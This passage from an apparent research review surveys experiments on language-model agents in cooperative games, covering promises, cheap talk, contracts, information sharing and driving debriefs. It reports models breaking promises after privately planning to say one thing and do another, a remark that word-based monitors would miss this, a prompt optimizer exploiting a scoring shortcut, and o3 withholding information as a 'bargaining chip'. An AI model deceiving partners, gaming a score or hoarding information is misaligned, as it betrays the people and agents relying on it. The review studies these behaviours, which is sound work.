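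|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse off | One of two promised volunteers backs out of a job that needs one | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse off | A diner who promised a cheap dish orders an expensive one and splits the bill | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better off | A diner who promised an expensive dish orders a cheap one | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better off | The only promised volunteer backs out, and everyone pays a penalty | 19.3% |

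Some of the win-win cases are hard to call harmfully dishonest. In one game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. Suppose one player has promised 0 and the others have all promised 5. If that player works at 5 instead, it breaks its promise but raises everyone's payoff, including its own, which goes from 0 to 5.

Sabotage may also be a gamble, since a lone volunteer who backs out may hope that someone else will step in. The classification cannot account for this because it assumes that the other agents will do what they announced.

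The researchers assigned the promises instead of letting the models make them, and they tested every possible promise against each set of announcements by the other players. A player that ignored its own promise and chose the best reply to the others would therefore count as breaking it 50% of the time in the three games with two options and 83% of the time in the three games with six, an average of 66.7%.

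GPT-5-mini broke its promise in exactly 66.7% of cases, with rates of 50% in each two-option game and 83% in each six-option game at every group size. It seems to have ignored the promise it was assigned. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, 29.4%, and always kept its promise in the public goods game. Four other models, including GPT-5-mini, broke theirs in about 83% of cases in that game, as a player that always contributed nothing would.

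Shi and colleagues assigned the promises so that every model faced the same situations. They argue that models willing to break an assigned promise would probably break one of their own, but a model may give less weight to a sentence that the prompt attributes to it than to a commitment it has just reached through its own reasoning.

To check whether the models acknowledged what they were doing, the study also had another model, GPT-5.1, rate their explanations for 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most explanations showed little or no awareness of having departed from the announcement. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the conflict without mentioning it. If the ratings are right, a monitor that searches for words like "lie" or "betray" would miss most broken promises.

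### Promises the models made themselves

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), the models made their own promises. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every player wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. After seeing the results, players rated how far they trusted each of the others, and they read those ratings before the next round.

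The models still broke many promises, but the rate depended heavily on the game. In groups of identical models, the rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2, from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick. The paper's stated range for a single model, 0% to 98.6%, actually combines Claude's lowest rate with Llama's highest. All-Claude groups kept every promise in the minimum-effort game, where players benefit from matching each other.

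In the games with the most broken promises, over 90% of the breaks followed a private plan to announce one thing and do another, so confusion or a late change of mind is unlikely to explain them. But the planning prompt had separate questions about what the player would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the answers could differ. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where it had planned only 4.5% of its breaks in advance.

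Some groups cooperated even though they often broke their promises. In the dining game, the five players each earn 3 points if everyone orders a cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders an expensive one. Groups of GPT-5.2 players announced cheap dishes, ordered expensive ones and earned 2.00 points. Groups of Llama players broke their promises just as often, but they announced expensive dishes, ordered cheap ones and earned 2.99.

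Honesty did not always lead to cooperation either. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the dining game together, both began by promising cheap dishes and ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dishes. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5 as they learned to predict each other, but they still earned 2.00 points each.

Some groups learned to keep more of their promises. Claude players in the dining game broke all of them in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 and Claude both became much more honest in the public goods game. In the volunteering game, however, GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises rose from 10% in the first round to more than 30% by the fifth.

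A lone Llama player did badly among other models. In the dining game it averaged 0.82 points with four GPT-5.2 players, who earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 with four Claude players, who earned 2.62. If the other four always ordered expensive dishes, each cheap order lowered Llama's payoff from 2 to −1.8 and raised each of theirs from 2 to 3.2. On that assumption, the averages imply that Llama ordered cheaply in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. The payoff gap between Llama and the others did not close over ten rounds, and it was wider when Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else.

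Shi and colleagues think Llama treats other players' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. This explanation fits the results from the mixed groups but not from the all-Llama groups, where each player received announcements of expensive dishes from the others and still ordered a cheap one. Replacing the other players' announcements with random ones would show whether the announcements affected Llama's orders.

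Llama's losses were also specific to certain games. Gaps between models were largest in the dining game, moderate in the public goods game and small in the games about volunteering, effort and visiting a crowded bar. In the dining game, one player's restraint directly saves the others money, so a trusting player is easy to exploit.

### Steadier play after talking

Even non-binding messages can make a model's behaviour more regular. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, measured how often models changed their move from one round to the next. Pairs of small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played four games for ten rounds. In half of the matches, they exchanged a one-sentence message before each move. On average, models changed their move 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them.

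The researchers made 96 comparisons, one for each combination of model, game and story around the game. Play became significantly steadier in 71 and less steady in 5, all of which involved stories about social life or teamwork.

Two models account for most of the average effect. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B switched moves more than 90% of the time, and most of their players alternated between the two moves for the whole match. They did so even in a game called Harmony, where cooperating is best whatever the other player does. Messages reduced their switching by 83.2 and 73.5 points, but reduced Gemma's by only 14.5 and Falcon's by 8.3. A model that merely avoids repeating its last answer would alternate in the same way, so messages may have corrected a quirk of these models more than a strategic problem.

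The content of the messages explains only part of the improvement. Lorè and colleagues replayed individual decisions with different texts in the prompt. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points, while an unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. For Granite, the latest message made almost no difference, so the steadiness over whole matches must have come from something else, such as earlier messages or the model's own words.

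In this experiment, mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 points in each game as switching fell, and average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round. Both rose even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where theory predicts that cheap talk has no effect. Less switching is not itself an improvement, because a player that defects in every round never switches.

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), by two of the same researchers, had already found that communication made play steadier in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same four models. It measured how far the average cooperation rate strayed from a smooth curve, which can miss instability in individual players. If half of them cooperate in odd rounds and the other half in even rounds, every player switches constantly while the average stays flat. Counting each player's switches avoids this problem.

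### What binding agreements add

Cheap talk leaves every player free to break its word, and in the public goods game with punishment it raised contributions but lowered payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested four arrangements that change what players can gain by cooperating.

Their players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. All had instructions to maximize their own points. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma. These are the four arrangements:

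- In repetition, players meet the same partners again and remember the last three rounds.
- In reputation, they meet new partners each round and see those partners' recent records. A fuller version also shows how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- In mediation, a player can hand its move to a mediator, whose rules are public and depend on who else has done the same.
- In contracts, players agree on payments between them that depend on what each one does.

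The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how a contract differs from a promise. In CoopEval's version, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. A promise to pay those 2 points would leave the original incentives unchanged, because the defector could break it and keep the points.

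A mediator can achieve something similar without payments. For example, it might cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, because the mediator never cooperates with a player who hasn't delegated.

The players designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, and all of them voted for any proposals they approved of. They then decided whether to use the winner. These are the average scores on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates:

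| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

"After selection" refers to a simulation in which models that earned more became more common, but the models did not change. Without any arrangement, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated with each other.

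Repeated play led to nearly full cooperation after selection, even though it doesn't bind anyone. Binding agreements made the most difference in the original mix of players, which included weaker ones. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a good mediator but accepted contracts more readily. Tewolde and colleagues also found that GPT-4o sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable", even when one action was clearly better.

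Reputation did poorly because models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts are easier to understand because they state the new incentives, while a record of past moves needs interpretation. He also notes that the study tested specific versions of each arrangement. A reputation system in which players agreed on what counts as good behaviour might do better.

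Contracts also divided the points unevenly, which the average score doesn't show. The Gemini version without reasoning earned 1.138, more than it would have if everyone had simply cooperated. Claude earned 0.557 and GPT-4o 0.450. Payments move points between players, so a contract can produce full cooperation and still leave one side with most of the gain. Unlike the fines in Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game, these payments don't destroy points.

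CoopEval did not test cheap talk because, in theory, cheap talk cannot resolve a social dilemma. But Lorè and colleagues' results suggest that it can still affect language models. A useful control would let players propose, discuss and vote on contracts that nobody enforces. Comparing this control with the enforced contracts would show how much of the 0.801 comes from enforcement and how much from negotiation.

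Messages would probably still be useful alongside binding agreements. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support cooperation among self-interested players, though the proof for the simpler form of reputation uses a weaker notion of stability. But universal defection is also stable, for instance when all players expect the others to reject the contract. The players then face a coordination game, and messages might help them as they did in the Stag Hunt.

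A contract could also expose the liar in El Mir and colleagues' experiment, because accepting it would be better evidence of a player's intentions than saying "stag". Suppose anyone who hunts hare must pay each of the other three players 1 point. A player who intends to join a successful stag hunt loses nothing by accepting. A lone hare hunter would lose all 3 of its points, so it has a reason to refuse. If it did, the others would know before the first round not to rely on it.

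Such contracts have not been tried with a planted liar, and Tewolde lists deceptive opponents among the tests still under way. They also require someone to observe what each player does and enforce the payments, which the software did automatically in CoopEval. They will not work where players cannot observe each other's actions or transfer their gains.

Contracts can also make an easy problem harder. In a Stag Hunt that Tewolde and colleagues included for comparison, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B reached the better outcome under every arrangement except contracts.

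## Training in stages to share information

Announcing "stag" takes no effort, but a useful warning often does, because someone first has to find out what to warn about. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether language models will pay for a fact that only helps another player, and whether training in stages makes them better at passing it on. ("Moral hazard" is an economist's term for the temptation to skimp on effort that others cannot see.)

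### The price of a warning

In the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, each of two players has a case with four options. The value of each option is visible, but one option is secretly unsafe, and the player should choose the most valuable safe one. A player can look up the unsafe option only in the other player's case.

Each player first either answers an easy question about its own case and earns 0.35 points, or makes a query and loses 0.10. The query reveals the other player's unsafe option, and the player that made it can then post a warning on a shared board. Finally, both players choose an option. A correct choice earns a player 0.15, and if both choose correctly, each gets another 0.50.

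If a player chooses correctly only after a warning, these are its payoffs:

| | Other player queries and warns | Other player answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Query and warn | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Answer own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

At these values the game is a Stag Hunt. A player who makes a query gains 0.05 if the other player also makes one and loses 0.45 otherwise, so querying is worthwhile only when the other is more than 90% likely to do the same. This threshold is much higher than the 0.67 in Madmoun and Lahlou's Stag Hunt and close to the 7/8 in Aumann's. As in Aumann's version, a player who does not intend to query still gains when the other does.

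A lone query also hurts the team, lowering the players' combined payoff from 0.70 to 0.40. The sharer's interest conflicts with the team's when the other player is also helping but queries cost more. If a query costs k, two players who both help earn 0.65 − k each, which beats the 0.35 each gets when both answer their own questions, as long as k is below 0.30. But a player whose partner helps can get 0.50 without helping, so it prefers to make a query only when k is below 0.15. When k is between 0.15 and 0.30, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

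Dividing the team reward unequally has the same effect. The reward for joint success totals 1 point. If a player receives a share s of it and its partner helps, a query changes that player's payoff by s − 0.35 − k, where k is the number of points deducted for the query. When k is 0.10, a player with less than 45% of the reward loses by helping, although its query raises the combined payoff from 0.40 to 1.10.

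Malenfant checked whether models follow this boundary by pairing them with a scripted partner that always helped. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra all switched to making queries when near the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 to 0.030. Claude Fable 5 made a query in 97.9% of the decisions where querying left it worse off, even though it answered every test question about the payoffs correctly. Opus did so in 46.3% of such decisions, and its explanations sometimes put the other player's safety first.

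That willingness did not always carry over to the full game, where Fable made queries only 26.7% of the time and its teams never succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's teams always succeeded, Opus's teams succeeded 77.8% of the time, and Muse Spark 1.1's teams 22.2%. Only three of fourteen open-weight models did better than random legal moves, which succeeded 11.7% of the time.

### A shortcut around the query

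Malenfant then tried to improve the players' prompts with GEPA, an existing method in which a model reviews records of its own games and rewrites its instructions to raise the score. When the game score was the only goal, Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

Muse had learned a shortcut. In the standard version of the game, the option with the highest visible value is always the unsafe one. The rules do not mention this, but the pattern shows up in the scores over many games. All three prompts that Muse produced told players to avoid the top option and take the next one. Two players who do this can also answer their own questions, so they score 1.00 each, while two who query and warn perfectly score 0.55. An optimizer given only the score should therefore prefer the shortcut.

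Two of the three Opus prompts also used it, while the third made a query every time. With its optimized prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol kept making queries and stayed at 0.55, so it missed a way to nearly double its score. Some of Muse's improvement also came from better-formatted answers. Before optimization, only 44.4% of its players gave valid answers throughout, and the software counts an unreadable final choice as the top option, which is the unsafe one.

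To confirm that Muse depended on the shortcut, Malenfant froze the prompts and moved the unsafe option. Team success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option was unrelated to value, and to 0% when it was always the least valuable one.

### Acquiring, communicating and using a fact

Malenfant's own method, CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer), also has GEPA propose new prompts, but judges them by playing each training game in four versions that look identical to the players. For each player, the unsafe option is the most valuable one in two versions and the second most valuable in the other two, so no rule based on visible values can be right in all four.

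The prompts go through a curriculum of four stages, each starting from the result of the last:

1. In the first stage, only the instructions for the opening move change. The software reports every fact correctly and makes the other player use it, so later mistakes cannot hide the value of a query.
2. The second stage forces the player to make a query and tests whether it reports the exact fact.
3. The third stage gives the player a correct warning and tests its final choice.
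4. The last stage removes all this help, and the players have to do everything themselves.

By supplying the missing half of each exchange, the early stages avoid the deadlock that faces agents who must invent a code.

CREDIT also replays each game with and without the query and compares the scores, counting both the penalty for the query and the lost 0.35. A query earns credit in the final stage only if it improves the score in all four versions of the game.

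That condition was almost impossible to meet. When both players query and warn correctly, their average score is 0.55. If one of them answers its own question instead, the average falls to 0.20 when the unwarned player guesses wrong but rises to 0.775 when it guesses right. A player that always guesses the top option is right in half of the versions, so the query gets no credit. None of the 32 validation games received credit in any of the three Opus runs, and between one and six did in the Muse runs. Training stopped anyway, because correct play was enough to reach the pass mark.

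The first stage has a more forgiving test: the worst result with a query must beat the worst result without one. In the example, these results are 0.55 and 0.20, so the query passes. The prompts for Opus and Muse did not change after this stage. Their gain came from rewriting the instructions for the opening move, and the later stages only confirmed that both models could already report and use a fact.

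### CREDIT without the shortcut

Malenfant tested the frozen prompts in all three versions of the game. These are the rates of team success:

| Model and training | Top option unsafe | Unsafe option unrelated to value | Bottom option unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, score only | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Muse, CREDIT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus, score only | 100% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| Opus, CREDIT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
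| Qwen3-4B, score only | 15.6% | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, CREDIT | 29.2% | 52.6% | 66.1% |

With CREDIT, Muse and Opus always queried, so moving the unsafe option did not hurt them. Two other small models improved less. OLMo-7B queried 99% of the time and reported nearly every fact correctly, but its teams succeeded in only 42% to 54% of games. Gemma 4B's teams succeeded in 26% to 48%. Both models passed the first two stages but used up their training budget in the third, so their main weakness was difficulty using a warning. Training in separate stages made this weakness easy to see but did not fix it.

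The unoptimized models are a tougher comparison than the shortcut prompts. Without training, Muse's teams succeeded 89.1% of the time when the unsafe option was unrelated to value and 100% when it was the lowest-value option. Taking the highest-value option is usually safe in the first version and always safe in the second. However, Muse's query rate was 51.1% in the standard game and about 86% in the other two, while Opus's was 90% in the standard game and almost zero in the other two. Players cannot tell the versions apart before making a query, so these baseline runs must have differed in some other way.

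Perfect team success also did not produce the highest possible score. If each option is equally likely to be unsafe, two players who always answer their own questions and take the top option average roughly 0.75, compared with 0.55 for CREDIT's players. If the bottom option is always unsafe, the same strategy earns 1.00. In these versions, constant querying is therefore worthwhile only if an unsafe choice does more harm than the game's scoring reflects, as it might with a real safety warning.

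CREDIT used fewer scoring calls than GEPA for every model, including 201 against 356 for Muse and 3,558 against 6,025 for Gemma. But CREDIT appears to count all four versions of a validation game as one call, so it may well have played more games in total.

Malenfant also trained the weights of some open models. After fine-tuning on scripted examples of the whole sequence, the success rate of SmolLM3-3B teams rose from 0.9% to 64.7%. Qwen3-0.6B learned only the first step, as its query rate rose from 0.4% to 74.5% but its teams succeeded in 0.7% of games.

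### Other games

Malenfant tried CREDIT with Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B in eight other games, including a Stag Hunt, a trust game and a public goods game with a threshold. In all eight, the prompts set the player's own payoff as the goal. Separate runs of four of the games used prompts with a social goal. Each game had its own measure of cooperation, such as truthful reporting or contributing exactly enough to reach the threshold.

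Across the 24 comparisons with ordinary score optimization, CREDIT had the higher average in 9, the lower in 11 and the same in 4. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. OLMo reported truthfully 63.3% of the time after CREDIT, 43.0% after score optimization and 27.6% with no training. But in a minimum-effort game, it coordinated efficiently 65.4% of the time after CREDIT and 99.5% after score optimization.

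In the trust game, both methods lowered total welfare even when they aimed at the social goal. OLMo players reached 95.8% of the welfare scale before training, 60.1% after score optimization and 55.2% after CREDIT. The trained players matched the game's target policy much more often, which suggests that the target was a poor guide to welfare. Malenfant concludes that CREDIT generalizes to other games, but it has no clear advantage over score optimization outside the game that inspired it.

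### Facts that cost nothing to share

A query cost gives players a reason not to help. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that reason in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* and found that some models still withheld information. In their game, ten copies of a model work for the same company for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, each needing four of the 100 pieces of information scattered among the agents. A public directory shows who holds what. Sending a piece is free, the sender keeps a copy, and the instructions tell everyone to cooperate and maximize the company's revenue.

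Agents that request everything they need, answer every request and immediately submit finished work complete about 204 tasks. Of eight models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, completing 79% of that number. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered all requests, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini reached more than 90% of the optimum. When software sent all the requests and the models had to answer them, they reached less than 20%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models could do the work but did not share information.

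o3's private notes support this. About 39% of them contained language about withholding or bargaining, and in one o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language. But o3-mini almost never used such language either, and it answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. It did much worse when the software sent the requests (17%) than when o3-mini sent its own (50%). The flood of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it, in which case the test measured more than willingness to share.

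Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. One was a short protocol telling agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit as soon as they can. Another paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The third hid the other agents' earnings, system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. These are the numbers of tasks completed:

| Model | Original game | Protocol | Sharing bonus | Less visible |
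|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |

The protocol was the only remedy that raised the average for every model. It is an in-context lesson, like the advice that backfired in the public goods game, but it describes the best policy for the game the agents are playing. The bonus helped o3 most, nearly tripling its output. GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol than from the bonus, even though Yadav and colleagues classify its problem as unwillingness to share. The model may have needed to be told that cooperating meant answering requests.

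Hiding information helped some models and hurt Claude Sonnet 4. This remedy removed three things at once, so it does not show whether comparing earnings had made the agents competitive. The results may also not apply well to newer models, since GPT-5.6 Sol paid to help its partner in all of Malenfant's baseline games.

### Debriefing after a crash

Agents can also use conversation in training. In *CoopReflect*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025) had language models drive simulated cars and discuss their failures afterwards, a method they first called LLM+Debrief. Every half second of simulated time, each driver chose a command such as "slow down" and could send a message in English.

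When a run failed because of poor cooperation, the drivers reviewed key moments and took turns proposing a joint strategy. Each then wrote its own summary, which went into its prompt for later runs. Training lasted up to 60 runs per scenario. For comparison, other drivers reflected on their failures alone. These are the shares of drivers who reached their destination in time without a collision:

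| Scenario | Untrained, silent | Untrained, messages | Reflected alone, silent | Reflected alone, messages | Debriefed, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking with a blocked view | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 34.4% | 94.4% |
| Red light | 6.7% | 38.9% | 5.6% | 47.8% | 93.3% |
| Left turn | 6.7% | 14.4% | 23.3% | 47.8% | 92.2% |
| Overtaking by agreement | 7.2% | 11.7% | 36.7% | 43.3% | 95.6% |
| Highway merge | 0% | 32.8% | 84.4% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
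| Highway exit | 66.1% | 46.7% | 67.2% | 45.6% | 81.1% |

Messages alone achieved little. The untrained drivers often left out what mattered or did not act on sensible messages. At the highway exit, messages lowered success by about 20 points, both before training and after the drivers had reflected alone. Debriefed drivers did best in every scenario, though their results at the exit varied widely between training runs. Some of these drivers came to use very short signals, such as "hold" and "go", because they had misunderstood longer messages.

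Each decision took about ten seconds of real time, far too long for driving. Cui and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to imitate the debriefed drivers' successful runs. It decided in under half a second and succeeded in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario. The small model did not write out its reasoning, but the cars still sent messages.

### Acting without the messages

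Cui and colleagues tested the debriefed drivers only with messages switched on, so it is unclear how much the drivers still needed the messages. This probably depends on the scenario. In the first three scenarios, a driver needs to know what is behind an obstacle at that moment, which no earlier discussion can reveal. No silent method succeeded in more than 36% of those runs. At a highway merge, the drivers mainly need a rule about who goes first, which they can learn in advance. Silent drivers who had reflected alone succeeded there 84.4% of the time, slightly more often than those who could also send messages.

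Muse stopped making queries for a similar reason. A fixed rule had replaced the information they provided, and that rule failed once the unsafe option moved. The simulated robots described earlier, which practised with messages and then acted without them, also had mixed results.

The merge would be a good place to test withdrawing messages from drivers who debrief after each run, preferably gradually during training, since a sudden change could itself cause failures. The fair comparison would be with drivers who also debrief but never send messages on the road.
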